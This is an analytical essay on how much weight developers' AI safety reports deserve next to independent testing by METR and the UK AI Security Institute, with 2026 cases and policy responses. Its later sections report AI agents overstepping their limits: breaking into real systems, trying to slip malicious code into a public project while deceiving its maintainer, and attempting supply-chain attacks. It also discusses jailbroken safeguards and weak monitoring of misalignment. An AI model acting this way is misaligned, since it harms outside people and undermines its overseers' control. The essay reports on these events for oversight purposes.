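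Developers have the most reason to go easy on themselves when they explain why a model misbehaved. Calvin's own list includes a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The company attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Customers and legislators would forgive a setup mistake, which is easy to fix, much more readily than a product with bad aims.

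### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much these motives matter. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that developers report danger in 40 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, while an independent tester reports it in 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones.

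Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are not. The developers warn about 80 of the dangerous ones and 80 of the safe ones, so half of their warnings are right. As a formula, the chance of danger after a warning is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 50 percent.

The same calculation gives the other results.

| What the reader hears | From the developer | From the independent tester |
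|---|---|---|
| A warning | 50% | 80% |
| An all-clear | About 14% | 5% |

The developer's warning raises the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20 to 50 percent, while its all-clear lowers it only to 14 percent. As the argument about reports against interest predicts, a developer's reluctance to warn makes its warnings more believable and its reassurances less informative. A hospital that would use the model only if the chance of danger were below 10 percent could go ahead after the independent tester's all-clear, but not after the developer's.

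If the developer also likes to sound powerful, and raises false alarms about 30 percent of safe models instead of 10, its warning raises the reader's estimate that a model is dangerous only from 20 to 25 percent. The developer still catches the same share of dangerous models, but its warnings have lost most of their value as evidence.

If the developer and an independent tester both give the all-clear, the chance of danger falls to about 3 percent, provided their mistakes are independent. But an outsider who reads only the developer's evidence will tend to miss whatever the developer missed. In the worst case, the outsider's all-clear adds nothing, and the chance of danger stays at 14 percent.

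If a tester never publishes its findings, the reader's estimate stays at 20 percent, however good the tests are. Private testing may make models safer in general, which would be a reason to start from a lower estimate, but it doesn't help the reader tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

Nobody knows how often each tester's reports are wrong. Measuring this would require comparing the reports with a list of models known to be dangerous or safe, and no such list exists for catastrophic risks.

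### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller cannot gain by keeping quiet. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and can prove it at no cost. If they all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so sellers with goods better than 50 have a reason to prove it. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller's goods lie between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so sellers above 25 prove their quality too. This continues until only the seller of the worst goods has nothing to gain from disclosure, and buyers can correctly assume that a silent seller's goods are the worst.

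Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and people used it anyway. By the logic above, Google should have published one on launch day, because customers would otherwise have assumed the worst.

The theory depends on conditions that AI developers do not meet. A developer cannot easily prove a result from a private test, and publishing the details may help attackers or rivals. Readers often don't know which tests a company ran, so they cannot tell when a report with ten results has left out an eleventh.

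Another difference, probably a more important one, is that Grossman's buyers bear the consequences of poor quality themselves, so they care about it. A programmer who uses a model to write code loses almost nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, so the programmer has little reason to punish a developer that says nothing about pathogens. Most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers, and only governments can easily act for them.

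Readers also can't infer a bad result from silence when a rule explains the silence. British ministers generally refused to confirm which models the UK institute had tested, so their silence about a particular model was not evidence against it, even if the model had done badly.

METR's work with Anthropic offers a partial remedy. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The remedy is partial because readers still cannot see that material.

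### What system cards leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model cards from 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin had helped write. They chose OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4, and the longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google DeepMind published in June, three months after the model's launch. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

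Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were met only partly, and the remaining seven were not met by any card. For example, no card gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

The cards look worse when judged one test at a time. Anthropic's card at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-described test, while Google's met at most 5 of 19 for any test. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one set of laboratory questions and 8 of 22 for another.

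Two of the omissions made a model look less worrying than it was. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format probably hid o3's improvement over o1, but OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation because it came out after the system card.

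Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is rough. Even so, a comparison with experts is much more useful for judging risk than a comparison with earlier Gemini models.

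Two examples do not establish a pattern, and the study left out trials with human participants and attempts to break safeguards, which STREAM does not yet cover. The cards also date from early 2025, and some later ones are several times longer. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical card was probably worse.

Staufer and colleagues looked at a wider range of documents, scoring 20 evaluation reports, by developers and outsiders, from October 2023 to February 2025. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine items, depending on how fully it covered the item, and the average score was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of the evaluation, at 1.30, and on what the testers evaluated, at 1.25. They scored very low on the testers' access to the model and their resources, at 0.35, and on how the testers were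 chosen and paid, at 0.15. Twelve of the 20 described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background.

Readers need those facts to judge the motives behind a report, and testers outside the companies often left them out too. The two joint reports by the British and American institutes scored about 1.2 each, against 0.89 for OpenAI's o1 card. But the UK institute's anonymised report of 2024 scored only 0.67, METR's reports ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, and Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 scored highest, at 1.44. Staufer and colleagues measured how much the reports disclosed, not the quality of the tests, so a poor test with a thorough write-up could score well.

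*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies as a whole, on many subjects besides safety. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. The decline is partly due to changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI.

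Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all scored in the middle, as if each wanted to avoid a low score but saw no benefit in a high one. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, with little pressure from the industry as a whole. If silence hurt companies as much as Grossman's and Milgrom's theory predicts, that pressure would exist.

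### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR check its reasoning as well as its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI taking over research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a "no", and also criticised the survey's small sample and its framing.

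METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, but for other reasons. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. But by May, METR's own tests had shown that the model could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. So a developer's conclusion can be right even when its argument is poor, but a reader with only the developer's report would have had no good way to tell whether the conclusion was right.

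Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by mid-July. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that these models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

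Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and because of these they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring and would have had no way to find out.

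Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Good safeguards might protect against both these models and their successors, but the successors may be able to do more harm.

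Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording and methodology after Anthropic's feedback, without changing any of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the veto creates the same problem as a card with a missing test, because the public might never learn of an outsider's report that a company had blocked entirely.

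METR then received much more access and published two further assessments on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The same review work exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators,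 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A developer's two motives conflict here, because a higher figure would have impressed investors but also suggested greater danger. The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which made the danger sound more remote than Anthropic thought it might be.

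METR's second publication of 5 November measured the speed-up directly. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the number would have been very misleading in a system card without the benchmark figure beside it.

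Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The situation had been better in the spring, when METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

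Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties.

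Gyges is right about authority. The point about independence is harder to judge, because METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic in public, including over the miscounted survey answer and the warning threshold. But it has also agreed each time that the risk was low, often relying on material Anthropic supplied. Even if everyone at METR is honest, its agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement from a tester who had gathered all the evidence independently.

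### What only the developer can know

Outsiders would find it very hard to replace developers' reports. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary METR drafted for the system card, though METR approved the final text.

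Developers also learn about problems earlier. Anthropic's staff use new models before the public does, and some of those models never go on sale. A tester who waits for the launch may first see a model weeks or months after the company started working with it.

Some evidence exists only in a company's own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems three times during cybersecurity tests, because someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that this search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other case as serious.

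No government institute could have done this search without Anthropic's records, and an ordinary customer would never have learned of the incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but its staff found the missing transcripts only while assembling material to share with METR. The prospect of outside review made the company's own work more complete before METR had read anything.

Developers were also candid about risks before there were rules on disclosure. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card four months before companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports. Without system cards, the public would have had almost nothing to read about frontier AI risk in 2023 and most of 2024.

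### Which claims can an outsider check?

Scores on public tests are the easiest to check once a model is on sale, because anyone with some money and skill can rerun the test. SecureBio did this with o3, and the US institute did it with DeepSeek's models. The tester has to use the same version of the model and the same test format, which the model card may not describe in enough detail. Outsiders can also check claims of striking new abilities if the developer gives them access, as the UK institute did when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview.

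Outsiders can partly check a developer's claims about safeguards by attacking the product. A successful attack disproves a claim that the safeguards are secure, but even if many attacks fail, a better attacker might still succeed. Developers also change their filters after launch, so a test result may no longer hold a few months later.

Results from private tests are much harder to check. A reader can look for gaps in the description, as Reed and colleagues did, and check whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. But an outsider who wanted to repeat Anthropic's virus reconstruction trial would have to recruit experts and probably obtain a version of the model without its usual filters, which the company does not sell.

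Outsiders cannot check claims about what happens inside a company unless it gives them access. Such claims include how well the company monitors its own agents, how much AI speeds up its research, and whether there were tests that the card does not mention. A developer's statement that it found no sign of hidden misalignment is the hardest to check, because an outsider would need the training records, the internal transcripts and the model's full reasoning. Even with the internal report, METR's reviewers could not confidently rule misalignment out.

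## What changed when the UK institute published named results in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) attributes this to the model's ability to find and exploit critical security flaws quickly. About 50 companies got access. Some critics called the restrictions overblown or a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. They had some reason for suspicion, since such warnings also advertise a model and few outsiders could try this one.

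Within about two weeks, the UK institute published its own test results for the model. Readers could now compare Anthropic's claim with a government's measurements while people were still debating the claim.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which was the institute's set of capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

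Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to chain many steps together, so the institute also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates the 32-step attack on a corporate network that the two institutes later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

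The institute had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network, which had no active defenders. The test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against targets other than small, weakly defended businesses.

The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle that equipment.

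The results may also understate what the model can do. The institute allowed it up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on the ranges, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might get further.

### GPT-5.5 and a stronger Mythos

At the end of April, the institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the expert exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Two slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, solved about half. Mythos Preview's score was down from 73 percent two weeks earlier, perhaps because the institute had changed the exercises or repeated the runs.

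In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version was the first model to complete both ranges.

| Model | Expert exercises solved | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 73%, later 68.6% | 3 of 10 | None |
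| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had received the newer version on 7 April. The institute's first report therefore described a weaker model than the one those companies were already using, and included no warning of this. Pre-deployment testing always carries this risk, because developers keep improving a model after they hand over a copy. Anthropic gave the institute the newer version within weeks, so there is little reason to suspect it meant to mislead anyone.

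The May post also gave estimates of how fast cyber capabilities were improving across the field. In November 2025 the institute had calculated that the length of cyber task leading models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, but the institute could not tell by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could not use them to find the limit of the model's ability.

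### How others used the results

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to the GPT-5.5 evaluation on 30 April and pointed out that a model comparable to Mythos was now available to everyone. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) made the same point two weeks later in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, or had limited the release of Mythos because it was short of computing power.

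The institute's results do not support that conclusion. When two companies have similar models and only one puts its model on sale, it could mean either that the cautious company was too careful or that the other was too bold. The same evaluation gave some reason to worry about OpenAI's choice, because the institute's testers needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 comply with every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

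Willison and Schneier also relied on a comparison with the earlier version of Mythos Preview, so they overstated how similar the two models were.

The results also improved the institute's reputation. In a Bloomberg column of 7 May, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, Olson (2026) argued that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI.

The most careful use of the results came in June, when the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The index included the institute's cyber ranges and counted each of the institute's four exercise levels as a separate benchmark. On this index, the newer Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

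Epoch AI still depended partly on developers, because several of the other scores came from their system cards and announcements. It had to read the institute's scores off charts, and it could not use the newer model's success on "Cooling Tower" because the institute had not published the average number of steps. The institute could have fixed both problems by publishing a short table of results.

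### Which of Anthropic's claims held up?

Anthropic had claimed a "leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The public evidence is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

The institute's results support the claim about exploitation, though some of the numbers are weak evidence. More than a third of the time, chance alone would produce a gap as large as six complete runs against three between two equally good models. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed a range that no other model had completed, and Epoch AI found a clear jump across many benchmarks that the institute did not run. The institute described the improvement on capture-the-flag exercises as continued progress and used "significant improvement" only for the longer simulations.

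The institute tested the models on exercises and simulated networks, so it could not establish how good Mythos Preview was at finding unknown flaws in real, heavily checked software. Schneier's headline therefore went beyond what the institute had measured. XBOW, a security company that ran its own tests, found that Mythos Preview detected about 11 flaws for each one it missed, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5. XBOW also thought that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often better value.

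Evidence from real software is mixed. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. However, spending on the search had also risen sharply, with Anthropic offering its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too.

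The institute's work added caveats to Anthropic's broader suggestion that the model was too dangerous to release. A roughly comparable model was on general sale within weeks, and nobody was defending the network that Mythos Preview took over. Whether Anthropic was right to hold the model back also depends on how well its safeguards would have worked and how quickly companies could repair their software, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure. Such a test also can't show why Anthropic held the model back.

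Still, the institute had supplied evidence that Anthropic could not easily have produced. With no product of its own to sell, it had run rival companies' models through the same tests and stated the limits of those tests plainly. Before that, readers had little reason to believe Anthropic's warning if they distrusted the company, and little idea how much to worry about a well-defended network even if they trusted it.

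### GPT-6 Astra and the institute's own incident

The institute's later reports covered different questions. In July it found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

On 4 August the institute disclosed an incident in its own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused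 the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

Going by the totals, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because customers could not buy the models in the form tested and a faulty instruction made some tasks seem impossible. Most of the actions were also part of one connected line of activity. But the faulty instruction was not the whole cause, because the agents sometimes misbehaved even when they could have solved the task as intended.

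Like a developer writing a system card, the institute was reporting on its own conduct. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Those admissions make its account more believable, as does its stated intention to have METR conduct an outside review. The government was less open with reporters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the government did not make the institute's staff available for comment.

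The institute published this account a week after its security team noticed the problem. It could not yet say how far the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. In October it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

Meanwhile, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in simulations. On 28 September, it reported that the model attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 25 days earlier, and six days after publication it added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in all settings. The institute's finding gave readers a concrete reason to take that warning seriously. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security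 firm's article by Gooding, also drew attention to independent evidence that the model exceeded its permitted scope.

### Why could the institute publish in 2026?

The institute kept most results private in earlier years, probably because it depended on developers for access. It still depended on them in 2026, so either developers had become more willing to see results published or something else must have changed.

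The institute almost certainly needed Anthropic's consent in April, because Mythos Preview was not on sale and could not have been tested without the company's help. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the results, which made its warning more credible. It supplied a newer version soon afterwards, which suggests that it did not object to the first report.

Developers' consent explains the reports that followed less well, because OpenAI gained little from the news that testers had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, or that GPT-6 Astra behaved worse than its predecessors in one respect. Developers may have come to accept unflattering reports, or their agreements with the institute may never have given them a veto.

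Public alarm over Mythos fits the timing of the institute's April report. Anthropic's announcement had left companies wondering how urgently to improve their defences, and the government could not easily persuade thousands of them to act on the results of a secret test. The report ends with security advice and refers businesses to the National Cyber Security Centre. But alarm cannot be the whole explanation, because the institute had already published named results on misaligned behaviour in November 2025.

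Most of the results on named models that the institute published between April and October 2026 concerned cyber abilities or models attempting cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Defenders can act on such findings by repairing software, while the public can do much less with the news that a model is good at biology. This focus on cyber risk explains which results appeared, but not why the institute began publishing more often in April, because it had been testing hacking skills since 2023.

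There is little sign that the institute formally changed its policy. Its list of posts contains no announcement of a change, and in January the AI minister had repeated the old position that the institute would publish where possible. The institute had a new director, Henry de Zoete, by September, but no public evidence links his appointment to its publishing.

The best explanation for the named results in April is therefore that the public was worried about cyberattacks and the developer stood to gain from publication. By September the institute was also publishing results that a developer had less reason to like, which suggests that naming models had become more normal, at least for cyber risk.

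### The American request for first access

The institute's access to new American models also depends on the US government. President Trump's June executive order put American officials ahead of any other "trusted partner", as *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out at the time. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that developers would need government approval for their lists of early partners, although a White House official called participation voluntary.

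Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in September, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

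The White House wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, since a model that can break into government systems is safer to share once officials have repaired those systems. But even a short delay could leave the British testers time for only the lightest checks before release.

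A senior official also told Politico that the policy had been for American agencies to review first "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless American agencies had previously gone first without delaying the institute's access.

The Trump administration soon reversed the restriction, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of the story as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher describes the restriction as an order, while the other reports call it a request. The difference probably mattered little to Anthropic, because the same government had blocked two of the company's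 models that summer.

None of these reports links the request to the institute's publications. The institute once had reason to fear that developers would withdraw access if it embarrassed them, but in this case it lost access because of a foreign government's security policy, so publishing less would probably not have preserved that access.

The institute can sometimes publish a report even after losing early access. Four days after Politico's story, it published critical findings on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. But Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations, so the institute could not test it as a customer. Developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, and to test those the institute needs the cooperation of both the company and the US government. Narayan's lobbying restored the institute's access,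 but gave it no known legal right to test the next model.

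## How much weight did developers' evidence carry in policy?

Policymakers use evidence about AI risk to decide whether a risk deserves attention, to set the legal threshold at which a rule applies, and to justify action against a particular company. Each use calls for a different standard of evidence. A credible warning is enough to put a risk on the agenda, because officials can then look into it. A threshold needs something regulators can measure the same way for every developer. Action against one company needs specific evidence that the company can see and contest.

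Developers' evidence had the most influence on the policy agenda and less on thresholds. In the most drastic American action against a developer, officials relied on a private report by a different company.

### How Mythos reached the agenda

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models eight weeks later. In between, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent took charge of the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attackers might use it against the global financial system. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had spent the previous ten weeks working with the government as officials developed the order's approach, which means this work began around 21 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement.

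The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained the order by pointing to models that can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. This description closely matches Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but by June it also matched the UK institute's published tests, and American officials had probably seen private results too. The documents show that Anthropic's warning came first and that the company had a part in the policy, but not that officials relied on its word. Mythos probably prompted the order, though this is an inference.

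The order's details owed more to bargaining. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer could share it with other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued a longer review would slow product releases. The UK institute's most thorough tests can take several weeks, which 30 days allows for, but 14 would often have been too short.

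### Incidents that the companies disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Members of Congress from both parties responded within weeks. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Two days later, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Bessent to ask how the government could oversee models that companies use internally but never release. His two main examples were the companies' July incidents (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

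On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Their evidence on security was what OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about their own models. Their warning about unemployment also drew partly on predictions by AI companies' chief executives.

A longer letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the same day by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), used a wider range of evidence. The signatories cited the UK institute's account of its own testing incident, which was only six days old. They also used Anthropic's own research to question the company's explanation. Anthropic had blamed operational failures rather than misaligned goals, on the grounds that the models believed the internet access was simulated. The lawmakers pointed out that this seemed to rest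 on the models' written reasoning, which an earlier Anthropic paper had found often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had checked the belief in any other way.

Lawmakers depended more on Anthropic's disclosure than on OpenAI's. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's model attacked, detected the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its model was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret for long. Nobody noticed the Anthropic incidents for months, until the company searched its records.

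The developers also controlled how much Congress learned. The lawmakers asked OpenAI and Anthropic to release the logs of the incidents. Both replied, but neither released any logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar. Anthropic did not say how often in the past year a model in internal use had gone beyond its authorised environment. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had mentioned earlier incidents in May and June in a footnote but had not counted or described them. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI concluded that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

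### Who supplied the evidence for thresholds?

California has the clearest official record of what policymakers read. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, arguing that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill, led by Zoe Lofgren, had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. At the time, neither government institute had published a result for any named model.

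Newsom then commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out in June 2025. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto, and that companies' "own reporting" showed worrying jumps in capability. They cited OpenAI's "medium" risk ratings, Anthropic's decision to add stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them, and Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks.

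The Californian experts' section on changes since the veto cites no test by either government institute. The institutes' two joint reports from late 2024 were available but covered older models, and the institutes had published nothing on the models that worried the experts in 2025. Besides developers' evidence, the experts drew on an international scientific report by 96 independent experts. They also warned that models can often detect when they are being tested, so evaluations might underestimate the danger.

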